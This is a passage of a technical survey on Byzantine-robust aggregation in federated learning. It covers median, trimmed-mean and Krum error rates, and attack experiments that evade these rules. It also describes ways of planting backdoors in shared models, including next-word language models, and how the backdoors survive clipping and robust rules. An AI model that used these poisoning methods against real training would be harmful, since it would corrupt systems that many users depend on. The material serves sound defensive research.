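
$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}.$$

For the median it is on the order of

$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}} + \frac{1}{s}.$$

The term $1/\sqrt{sn}$ is the sampling error from having only $sn$ examples in total, and it is present even without Byzantine participants. The term $(f/n)/\sqrt{s}$ is the error they add. Each honest participant averages over $s$ examples, so honest values typically differ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, and a Byzantine share $f/n$ can shift the aggregate by about that fraction of the honest spread.

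The extra 1/s for the median comes from skewness. A skewed distribution has a longer tail on one side, which pulls its mean away from its median. Averaging over many examples makes the distribution of the participants' gradients more symmetrical, so the gap shrinks as s grows, but adding participants does not reduce it.

With 100 participants, 100 examples each and a Byzantine share of 0.1, all three terms equal 0.01. Ignoring constants, the rate is 0.02 for the trimmed mean and 0.03 for the median. The next table keeps the Byzantine share at 0.1 and varies the other two numbers. Its third column gives the rate for the plain mean when everyone is honest.

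| Examples each (s) | Participants (n) | Plain mean, nobody Byzantine | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

If a tenth of participants are Byzantine, recruiting a hundred times as many in the same proportion barely helps. Giving each participant a hundred times as much data cuts the trimmed mean's error tenfold. With only one example per participant, the median's guarantee is nearly useless, no matter how many participants there are.

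Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than $(f/n)/\sqrt{s} + 1/\sqrt{sn}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median when s is at least about as large as n. They derive the limit from a simple learning problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The first term comes from an argument much like the one with the two trios of participants. If single examples have a noise of 1 and s is 100, each honest participant's average has a noise of 0.1. The honest values are then distributed almost identically whether the true mean is 0 or 0.028, and a Byzantine tenth of the participants can send values that make up the difference. The server receives the same mixture of values in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.014 in one of them.

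In this case the median is about as good as a rule can be. If there are many participants and the Byzantine tenth all send huge values, the median of the whole list is the 55.6th percentile of the honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, this is 0.014 above the true mean.

### What the rates assume

The first assumption, that everyone's data come from the same distribution, is the one federated learning is most likely to break. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call it "seldom true in practical settings". For example, hospitals see different patients, and phone users write about different things. Like Krum's theorem, the rates don't account for the local training steps of federated averaging.

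The upper and lower limits match only for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses are not strongly convex. For other smooth losses, Yin and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes about as small as the rates above at some point in training, but as with Krum, this does not guarantee a good model.

The trimmed mean's proof requires the gradients to be sub-exponential, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than in an exponential distribution. The median's proof needs only a limit on the variance and the skewness. The median can also be used without knowing f, whereas the trimmed mean requires t to be at least f, and its error grows with t. An operator who trims 30 per cent at each end to be safe, when only 10 per cent are Byzantine, raises the rate in the first row of the table from 0.02 to 0.04.

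The simplified rates also leave out the number of parameters, d. If every parameter is about equally noisy, the Byzantine term in the full theorems exceeds the lower limit by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ for the median and d for the trimmed mean. For a model with a million parameters, these factors are roughly a thousand and a million. "Optimal" here describes how the rates depend on s, n and f/n when d is fixed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on d may not be the best possible and leave the question open.

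The median's theorem has a further condition that rules out most real models. Among other things, it requires

$$\frac{f}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\dots)}{n-f}} < \frac{1}{2},$$

where the logarithm contains the total number of examples and some properties of the loss. The square root alone must be below one half, so n − f has to be more than four times d times the logarithm. This means more than four honest participants for every parameter in the model. For a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, which has 7,850 parameters, it comes to over 31,000 honest participants. Yin and colleagues ran their own logistic regression with 40. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, though it pays with the larger factor d in its bound.

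So the experiments test the rules well outside the conditions of the median's theorem. The researchers divided 60,000 images of digits at random among the participants and made the Byzantine ones train on wrong labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. These participants otherwise followed the protocol, so their gradients were wrong but not conspicuously large. The accuracies on test images were:

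| Model | Participants (Byzantine) | Mean, nobody Byzantine | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy for the simple model. They recovered less of it for the neural network, where the median's accuracy was nearly seven points below that of training without Byzantine participants. In that run, each participant computed its gradient on only a tenth of its images at a time. A participant with wrong labels is a mild opponent because it doesn't adapt its update to the rule.

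Yin and colleagues also studied a procedure that is closer to merging finished models than to ordinary federated learning. Each participant trains the best model it can on its own data and sends the parameters once, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of all the models. For quadratic losses, they proved the same rate as for the median with many rounds. They also tested logistic regression with ten participants, one of which trained on random labels. The median of the finished models reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and the mean 83.7, compared with 91.8 for the mean when all ten were honest, so the median prevented about two-thirds of the damage. The result is much less informative for neural networks, since averaging good networks can produce a bad one.

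### One measure for all the rules

The guarantees of Yin and colleagues describe a finished model, so they are difficult to compare with those for Krum and the geometric median. Allouah and colleagues introduced a measure that applies to all of these rules. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, whichever set S of n − f updates, with mean $\bar v_S$, is the honest one. The coefficient $\kappa^*$ of Bareilles and colleagues is the smallest such $\kappa$. *Fixing by Mixing* proves the following values, with r = f/(n − 2f):

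| Rule | κ | n = 20, f = 5 | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (slightly modified) | 6(1 + r) | 9.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 9.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 9.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Trimmed mean, t = f | 6r(1 + r) | 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The trimmed mean's value follows from the argument about the honest range, sharpened a little. For one parameter, the deviations of the honest values from their own mean add up to zero. The sum of the deviations of the n − 2f surviving values is therefore equal to the deviations of the surviving Byzantine values minus those of the discarded honest values. There are at most f of the former and 2f of the latter, so at most 3f terms in all. If q Byzantine values survive, at most f − q Byzantine values were among those discarded at either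 end, so the server discarded at least q honest values at each end. This makes it possible to pair every surviving Byzantine value with its own discarded honest value that is at least as far from the honest mean. The squares of all 3f terms thus add up to at most twice the sum of squares of the honest deviations. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares, and dividing by $(n-2f)^2$ gives

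$$(\text{error})^2 \;\le\; \frac{6f}{(n-2f)^2}\sum_{i\in S}(v_i-\bar v_S)^2 = 6r(1+r)\times(\text{honest variance}).$$

The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared differences in each parameter, so adding up this inequality over all parameters gives the same $\kappa$ for whole updates. Earlier analyses of the median had a factor that grew with $d$ or $n$, and such a factor can reappear if the definition changes. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses an unsquared version of the definition, and its bound grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for the coordinate-wise median but not for the geometric median.

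For the two coordinate-wise rules, $\kappa$ limits the error in each parameter as well as the total error. In the million-parameter example with n = 20 and f = 5, the trimmed mean is at most $\sqrt{4.5}\times 0.01$, or about 0.02, from the honest mean in any parameter. For Krum and the geometric median, the bounds in the same table limit only the total error, which is at most 30.

The values of $\kappa$ are upper limits, so a rule with a smaller $\kappa$ can still have a larger error on a particular set of updates. In the seven-participant example, $\kappa$ is 6.7 for the trimmed mean and 11.1 for the median, but the two Byzantine participants can cause a squared error of up to 0.40 times the honest variance with the trimmed mean and 0.22 times with the median. Some of the values are also loose. Bareilles and colleagues improved Krum's, but they did not determine $\kappa^*$ for the median,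 the trimmed mean or the geometric median.

The last column of the table contains a difference that better proofs cannot remove. As f becomes small compared with n, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ goes to zero, as one would hope, since a rule that guards against almost nobody should be almost as accurate as the mean. The other three stay above a fixed level. Allouah and colleagues show this with ten honest participants, say, of whom five send −1 and five send +1, and a single Byzantine one that sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all output +1, because six of the eleven values are +1, so the squared error equals the full honest variance. The trimmed mean with t = 1 discards one value of each kind and outputs 1/9. The same happens with a thousand honest participants and one Byzantine, except that the trimmed mean's error becomes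 smaller still. (Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it before the server applies the rule, was designed to repair this.)

### Missing the mean with no attacker present

The Byzantine participant in that example hardly matters, since it only breaks a tie. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) object on this basis to the whole family of rules, which they call "middle-seekers". If an odd number of honest participants each send −1 or +1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median is always one of the values sent, −1 or +1, however many participants there are. Krum has the same problem, since it outputs one of its inputs.

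Their second example has a single peak, so the problem does not depend on the updates forming two groups. The values are all at least 1 and become rarer as they grow, with probability density $3/x^4$. The mean is 1.5 and the median is $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. Even with infinitely many honest participants, the median would be too low by 0.24, because it gives the rare large values that raise the mean no more weight than any other value above the middle. The trimmed mean is also too low, though by less. Discarding 10 per cent of the values at each end gives about 1.34, since those discarded at the top are much farther from the mean than those at the bottom.

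This does not contradict the rates of Yin and colleagues. The density $3/x^4$ has finite variance but infinite skewness in the sense their theorem uses, so it violates the assumptions for the median. Its heavy tail also violates those for the trimmed mean. The example with −1 and +1 has only mild skewness by the same measure, but s is 1 there, so the 1/s term allows an error as large as the one that occurs. If each participant sent the average of 100 such values, the updates would cluster around 0 with a noise of 0.1, and the median of many updates would be close to 0.

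The dispute is therefore about which conditions are realistic. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed noise is common in deep learning, especially in language tasks and with unbalanced data. They prove that on some simple convex problems, even with no Byzantine participants, ordinary averaging converges to the best solution but the median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many participants there are. In their view, earlier statisticians focused on high breakdown points and on keeping the output finite, and paid little attention to how good the output was.

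They also demonstrated the failure in training. They made a digit-recognition dataset in which each class was half as common as the one before, so the first class made up about half the images and the second about a quarter. They shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 honest participants, and had each participant compute its gradient on one image at a time. In a typical round, about eight participants had an image from the first class, four from the second, and four from the other eight classes. Gradients from the same class are much more alike than gradients from different classes, so those in the middle of the group nearly always came from the two most common classes. Models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum reached at most 75 per cent accuracy, which is the share of those two classes in the data, because they had not learned the other eight digits.

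The trimmed mean did not get stuck in this way. Karimireddy and colleagues say this is because it uses some of the gradients from the rare classes. It uses fewer of them as t grows, and at the largest possible t it is the median and would get stuck too.

They suggest that the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise in the gradients is nearly normal, but need more caution with small batches or heavy-tailed data. Large batches solve the problem in the digit experiment because all 16 participants draw from the same shuffled images, so every large batch contains some of the rare digits. A participant that holds only rare digits will still send an unusual update, however large its batches are.

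## Attack experiments against the rules

The proofs limit how far Byzantine participants can move the aggregate, but within that limit they may send whatever does the most damage. Sending 10 in the seven-participant example is not a clever choice, because every robust rule excludes a value so far from the rest. Suppose both Byzantine participants send 0.7 instead, the same as the lowest honest update. The honest mean is still 1.0, and the rules now return:

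| Rule | Aggregate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.914 | 0.086 |
| Median, geometric median | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 2 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Krum | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In this example, every robust rule does worse than plain averaging. The mean dilutes the two malicious low values with five honest ones. The trimmed mean discards two of the three 0.7s, but it also discards 1.05 and 1.35, the honest values that would have balanced the remaining 0.7. Krum returns 0.7 because the three identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours and so score lowest.

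All of these results lie within the honest range, so they do not contradict any theorem. The errors are small in a single round. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups measured what happens when such errors recur throughout training.

### Small shifts in every parameter

Earlier attacks and defences assumed that a hostile participant must change some parameters by a large amount. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small changes to every parameter can do as much harm. Their argument starts with the median. With 50 participants, 24 of them Byzantine, a majority is 26. If the Byzantine participants all send the same value for a parameter and two honest values lie farther out, the Byzantine value is the median. Trimming doesn't remove this value either, because it removes the honest values beyond it first.

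To estimate how far out the Byzantine value can be, Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution and find the point beyond which two values in 50, or 4 per cent, are expected to lie. This point is 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. The figure is somewhat too high, because only 26 of the 50 values are honest, and two values in 26 are expected to lie beyond about 1.43 standard deviations. With either figure, the tolerated shift is larger than the deviation of most honest values.

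If everyone's data come from the same distribution, the Byzantine participants can use their own data to estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates, so the attack needs much less knowledge than the proofs allow an attacker to have.

The researchers first measured how much damage a given shift does under plain averaging by having all participants shift every parameter by the same number of standard deviations. With a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on handwritten digits and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which honest participants disagree more, so one standard deviation is a larger change.

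They then tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with the same shift, making about 20 per cent of the 51 participants Byzantine. They report that accuracy dropped by 28 per cent under plain averaging, 45 per cent under a trimmed mean, 52 per cent under Bulyan and 66 per cent under Krum. These must be relative drops, since accuracy started at 59.6 per cent and could not fall by 66 points. The table converts them and adds an estimate of how far each rule's output moves in a single round, assuming ten Byzantine participants and normally distributed honest values.

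| Rule | Estimated shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, nobody Byzantine | 0 | 59.6% |
| Plain mean | 0.2 | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (variant centred on the median) | 0.5 | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 20% |

The order is the same in both columns. Krum outputs a Byzantine update unchanged, and its accuracy is close to the 20.9 per cent measured when every participant shifted its update. As in the million-parameter example, Krum still selects a noise-free update if its total error is at most about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which is exactly the size of a shift of one standard deviation in each of d parameters. A Byzantine update is therefore no farther from the honest ones than they are from each other, and its distance from the other Byzantine updates is zero. Even when only 5 per cent of participants were Byzantine, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

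Bulyan's first step makes matters worse here. It keeps 31 of the 51 updates, and if the ten Byzantine ones are among them, their share rises from a fifth to a third before the second step. Yet 51 participants are enough for Bulyan's guarantee to cover as many as twelve Byzantine ones.

Baruch and colleagues tested only the variant of the trimmed mean that Bulyan uses, and they expected other variants to behave similarly. By the same estimate, however, the ordinary trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median would each move by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than the plain mean moves but well below 0.5.

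Plain averaging did best in this experiment, though a single participant that sends a huge update still ruins it, so the researchers do not consider it a realistic choice. The robust rules stop the huge update and let through a small one that points the same way in every round. (A later remedy, momentum, averages each participant's updates over many rounds, which shrinks the honest spread in which such a shift can hide.)

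### Pushing the aggregate backwards

Gradient descent can tolerate an aggregate of the wrong length as long as it points roughly the right way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) pointed out that bounding the aggregate's distance from the honest mean does not guarantee the right direction. In one example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest mean but has the opposite sign, so a step based on it increases the model's error.

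Such reversals become easier as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains. If 12 of 25 participants are Byzantine and send values below all the honest ones, the median is the smallest of the 13 honest values. With normal noise, that value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient, so the median points the wrong way on average wherever the true gradient is positive but smaller than 1.67 standard deviations. Where the true gradient is negative, the Byzantine participants can do the same by sending values above all the honest ones.

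Reversed updates work against Krum only if they are small. In another example from the same paper, six honest updates range from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine participants send −0.1. Krum returns −0.1 because the three Byzantine updates are identical and lie just outside the honest range, which gives them lower scores than any honest update.

Xie and colleagues tested both ideas on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, starting the attack after training had made some progress. Twelve participants were Byzantine in the tests of the median, and eleven in the tests of Krum. The median failed when the Byzantine participants sent the honest mean with its sign reversed, scaled to either a tenth or ten times its length, and training stalled when they sent zeros. Krum failed when the reversed update was as long as the honest mean or shorter, but withstood one ten times as long. The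 researchers report these results as training curves averaged over ten runs, not as final accuracies.

These results help explain why the rules did so well in earlier experiments. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an attacker that sent a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which is the kind of update Krum excludes. Yin and colleagues tested the median against Byzantine participants that trained on wrong labels. Xie and colleagues think the wrong labels probably scattered the Byzantine values on both sides of the honest ones, where they did little harm.

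Their own experiments sit at the other extreme. Eleven or twelve of 25 is as many Byzantine participants as the rules can tolerate at all, and it tells us little about a group with one or two. Krum's theorem would apply to eleven of 25 only if the gradient were about 59 times as long as the total noise. Xie and colleagues accept that the existing theorems are correct and argue that they guarantee the wrong thing. They propose to call a rule Byzantine-tolerant if

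$$\langle g,\ \mathbb{E}F\rangle \ge 0,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $F$ the aggregate, so that on average the aggregate never points backwards. Krum's original definition already includes a stronger version of this condition, but the proof delivers it only at low noise. By itself the new condition is also rather weak, since a rule that always returned zero would satisfy it and never train anything.

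Fang and colleagues studied a smaller share, 20 Byzantine participants among 100, and tailored the attack to the aggregation rule. In each round, the attacker looked for updates that would move the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would have taken without the attack. To distribute the data unevenly, they split the participants into one group per class and sent each image to its own class's group with a probability of one half. The table gives accuracies on test images for three of their five tasks, against attackers who know everybody's updates (full knowledge) or only their own (partial knowledge).

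| Task | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Krum | 86% | 28% | 20% |
| | Trimmed mean | 88% | 77% | 48% |
| | Median | 87% | 81% | 71% |
| Digits, neural network | Krum | 89% | 25% | 23% |
| | Trimmed mean | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| | Median | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| Tissue images, neural network | Krum | 71% | 27% | 19% |
| | Trimmed mean | 83% | 31% | 31% |
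| | Median | 83% | 43% | 37% |

Krum did worst throughout this table, and neither of the other two rules consistently beat the other. Random updates with the same spread as the honest ones changed accuracy on digits by at most one point, so the damage came from tailoring updates to the rule.

Knowing the aggregation rule also helped the attacker. In tests of logistic regression on digits, updates fitted to Krum lowered accuracy under Krum to 30 per cent, but only to 85 per cent under the trimmed mean and 82 per cent under the median. Updates fitted to the trimmed mean left accuracy under Krum unchanged at 86 per cent. Keeping the rule secret would therefore have given an operator some protection, although Baruch and colleagues used the same updates against every rule they tested.

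Watching the training error would not have exposed these attacks, because it kept falling until training converged, though to a worse model. Fang and colleagues also tried giving the server test data and removing updates that made the model worse on it. Removing those that raised the loss worked well against updates designed to defeat the trimmed mean, but not against those designed to defeat Krum. This defense also requires the server to have representative data, which federated learning was meant to make unnecessary.

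The median and the trimmed mean have their best guarantees for logistic regression, yet the trimmed mean still lost 40 points there. Fang and colleagues attribute this to constants that the asymptotic rates leave out. Those constants can be large, but the experiments also used uneven data, which Yin and colleagues' theorems exclude, and the attacks on both rules grew stronger as the data became more uneven. The experiments therefore show how little the guarantees cover in practice, but are weaker evidence of how loose the bounds are where they do apply. Most of the experiments also used a single gradient step per round. With ten steps, the attack on the median was weaker but still raised the error rate by more than 30 per cent.

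The attacks became effective once more than 10 to 15 per cent of the participants were Byzantine, which is a very high share for a large deployed system, according to later benchmarks.

### Backdoors

An operator who tests the model will notice if an attack has halved its accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Byzantine participants who plant one want training to succeed, whereas most robust rules were designed to stop attackers from preventing convergence.

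Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated such backdoors on two tasks in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The first task was classifying CIFAR-10 images, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model label cars with a certain unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 users as participants, 100 of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model finish a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose.

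Under plain averaging, one participant could insert a backdoor in a single round. Accuracy on the backdoor rose immediately to nearly 100 per cent, and accuracy on everything else did not change. The attack is an instance of Blanchard and colleagues' result that a single participant can set the average to any vector U, here chosen to produce a backdoored model. The participant did not need to know the other updates, because honest updates are small late in training and mostly cancel out.

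The backdoor faded as honest participants kept training, and it faded faster if it was planted early or if their data resembled the chosen inputs. An attacker present in more rounds could renew it. In the image task, an attacker that controlled 1 per cent of the participants did as well on average as one that controlled 20 per cent but could only mislabel their training data.

Krum made the attack easier. It selects a single update instead of averaging, so a backdoored update doesn't have to outweigh the others. Late in training it also favours updates that barely change the model, since the honest ones scatter around the current parameters in all directions. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of getting its update selected. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that the coordinate-wise median protects against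 outright replacement of the model, but they found that it reduced accuracy. With no attacker present, the next-word model reached 16.2 per cent accuracy with median-based aggregation and 19.3 per cent with averaging.

The median protects against replacement of the model by one large update, but a backdoor may not need one. Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model using twelve Byzantine participants out of 51, whose values stayed within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated honest mean in every parameter. The backdoor was meant to make the model choose a particular class when an image had a small bright square in the corner. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6 per cent.

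| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Images with the square misclassified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean (variant centred on the median) | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |

An operator can notice a loss of four to eight points of accuracy if they know what to expect, but in a new training run they usually don't. On handwritten digits, the model learned the backdoor almost perfectly under all three robust rules and lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy.

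Averaging was again the safest rule, but only against this attack. When the researchers allowed a shift of up to one standard deviation on the digits, the averaged model fully learned the backdoor, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.6 per cent.

### Clipping long updates

To replace a model under averaging, a participant has to send a very long update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a simple response. The server chooses a bound M and shortens every longer update to that length before averaging:

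$$v_i \;\to\; \frac{v_i}{\max(1,\ \|v_i\|/M)}.$$

This is called norm clipping or norm bounding, after the norm $\|v_i\|$, the length of the update. It keeps the direction of an update but limits its contribution to the average to M/n, so a strongly diverged copy still has some influence, but no more than any other participant is allowed. The server does not need to know f. It also does not need to compare updates, which makes clipping easier to combine with secure aggregation, provided that participants can prove that their updates are short enough.

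In the seven-participant example, a clipping bound of 1.5 leaves the honest updates unchanged and reduces the two Byzantine updates from 10 to 1.5, giving a mean of 1.14. If the Byzantine participants send −10 instead, the mean is 0.29. Clipping limits an update's distance from zero, not from the centre of the honest updates, so it is much less effective against updates that point in the opposite direction to the honest ones.

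Sun and colleagues used digits from 3,383 writers, treating each writer as one participant with about 100 images, and drew 30 participants per round. The backdoor was meant to make the model read sevens by 30 particular writers as ones. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3 per cent of the participants, and it knew the bound to which update norms were clipped. In most rounds, nine-tenths of the honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped. In experiments without a tight bound, the backdoor worked less well when the attacker controlled fewer than 1 per cent of the participants.

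A bound of 3 limits the attacker's contribution in each round to 3/30 = 0.1, about a twentieth of the length of a fairly long honest update. The setting also helped the defence, because Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled sevens by the same 30 writers, so ordinary training kept correcting the model. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had images with the backdoor feature.

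Later measurements suggest that the effect of a bound on backdoors depends heavily on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment on other data. On CIFAR-10, a bound reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90 to 26 per cent without affecting ordinary accuracy. The rate remained between 60 and 70 per cent for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, and 43 per cent for one in a model that classifies the sentiment of short messages. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping with noise on next-word prediction, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The backdoors still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop them greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

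### Rare inputs

Clipping works only if the backdoor requires updates with a large norm. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the norm required for variations on one sentence, "pasta from Astoria is delicious". The original required a norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" reduced it to 26.7, and replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Teaching a model to finish an unusual phrase with a common word requires a smaller update, probably because the backdoor has less prior learning about the phrase to undo.

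In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) focused their reply to Sun and colleagues on backdoors for rare inputs, which people would easily classify but which hardly ever occur in the training or test data. Formally, each such input has a probability of at most some small number p. One of their backdoors made an image classifier label one airline's aeroplanes as trucks, and another made a sentiment classifier label positive messages about a certain film director as negative.

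A backdoor on rare inputs lasts longer because honest participants have few examples with which to correct the model. The attacker can also leave the model's behaviour on common inputs almost unchanged, which keeps the malicious update small. Wang and colleagues report that such backdoors succeeded on image, text and handwriting tasks when 0.5 to 1 per cent of all participants were hostile, and that suitably prepared ones survived norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. They do not claim to defeat every possible defence. Such a backdoor affects fewer people than the attacks in the earlier experiments, though it may affect nearly all members of some small group.

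A backdoor can avoid being corrected by honest participants' updates without using naturally rare inputs. Aramoon, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Federated Learning*, tested six defences on traffic signs and house numbers, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Even though they shortened every update to the length of the shortest one in the round, they found norm clipping, clipping with noise and the geometric median ineffective, particularly against attackers who enlarged their updates. They argue that because no honest image contains the white square, the backdoor does not contradict what honest participants teach the model, whereas training it to read a seven as a one would.

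Aramoon and colleagues proposed that the server average the updates within small groups and then apply a robust rule to the group averages. Averages of c updates have roughly 1/c of the variance of single updates, which leaves less room to disguise a malicious update as normal variation, and the server never has to inspect anyone's individual update. All six defences did better with grouping, and Krum improved most. The comparison favours grouping, though, because they kept the number of contaminated inputs to the rule the same in both cases. With groups of five, the share of hostile participants is therefore only a fifth as large with grouping as without it. Grouping also lowers the breakdown point. If 75 participants form 15 groups of five, eight Byzantine participants in eight different groups contaminate a majority of the averages, so 11 per cent of the participants can be enough to defeat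 the median.

Stricter filtering harms some honest participants. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out attackers also removed users whose data were merely diverse. An honest participant with unusual handwriting is hard to distinguish from an attacker who wants such handwriting misread, because both send updates about rare inputs.

### Close in parameters, different in behaviour

The backdoor experiments show that bounding the distance or angle between the aggregate and the honest mean does little to constrain the model's behaviour on one particular input.

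Imagine a very simple model with a million parameters that computes a score by multiplying each feature of an input by one parameter and adding up the results. Honest updates have a noise of 0.01 in each parameter, as in the earlier example, so they typically lie at a distance of 10 from their mean. Now take an input with 1,000 features equal to 1 and all others equal to 0. If the 1,000 matching parameters each move by 0.005 in the same direction, the score for this input changes by 5. The parameter vector has moved by only

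$$0.005 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.16,$$

or about one-sixtieth of the distance of an ordinary honest update. The score of an input that shares none of these features doesn't change at all.

Independent noise of 0.01 in the same 1,000 parameters, twice the size of the planted changes, would typically change the score by only about 0.3 because most of it cancels out. The planted changes have a larger effect because they all push the score in the same direction. The median and the trimmed mean do not exclude them, since both rules allow shifts of about 0.005 in every parameter when five of 20 participants are Byzantine.

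Baruch and colleagues' backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 shifted each parameter by at most 0.2 standard deviations, which put the backdoored updates at most a fifth as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. By Krum's measure, the backdoored updates were better than honest ones.

A theorem by Wang and colleagues suggests that such short distances are common in neural networks. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. Under mild conditions, a model with an adversarial example can also be backdoored by moving its parameters a distance of at most a constant times the size of the change to the input, where the constant depends on the model and the data. This is possible because a network's first layer multiplies inputs by parameters, so a small change to the parameters can affect later layers in the same way as a small change to the input.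 Since researchers do not know how to build networks without adversarial examples, they cannot expect to rule out nearby backdoors either. The theorem establishes only that a backdoored model exists nearby. The attacker must still move the aggregate there despite the honest updates.

Inspecting the finished model is not a reliable defense. Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

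A copy's parameters can also be far from the others even though the copy is harmless. Reordering a neural network's hidden units together with their connections may change its parameters a lot while leaving its outputs exactly the same. A distance-based rule would exclude this copy and might accept a backdoored one whose parameters had hardly changed. The rules are proven to prevent a strongly diverged copy from dominating the parameters, but the copy that gained the most influence in these experiments had usually diverged very little.

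## Proofs about small deviations repeated over many rounds

The robustness coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the other rules limit the error of the aggregate in a single round. Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an error too small to notice in any one round can still determine the final model if it is repeated.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a parameter hardly affects the loss, so its true gradient is close to zero. The honest noise in the aggregate has a standard deviation of 1 each round, and Byzantine participants shift the aggregate by 0.1 in the same direction every round. Noise from different rounds mostly cancels, so after $T$ rounds its sum is typically about $\sqrt{T}$, while the shifts add up to $0.1T$. After 100 rounds, both are about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the noise adds up to about 100 and the shifts to 1,000.

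Most parameters do affect the loss, and its curvature limits how far a constant shift can move them. If the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$, its gradient is $\mu x$ and its minimum is at $x = 0$. A constant shift $b$ turns the aggregate into $\mu x - b$, so training converges to $x = b/\mu$, where the loss is $b^2/(2\mu)$ above its minimum. With $b = 0.1$, the parameter ends at 0.1 if $\mu = 1$ but at 10 if $\mu = 0.01$, and further rounds do not reduce this error.

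In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested whether the small-shift attack by Baruch and colleagues succeeds because its shifts accumulate. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a trimmed mean and reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, without changing its size. Training then converged normally. In the original attack, the shifts in consecutive rounds pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means identical directions).

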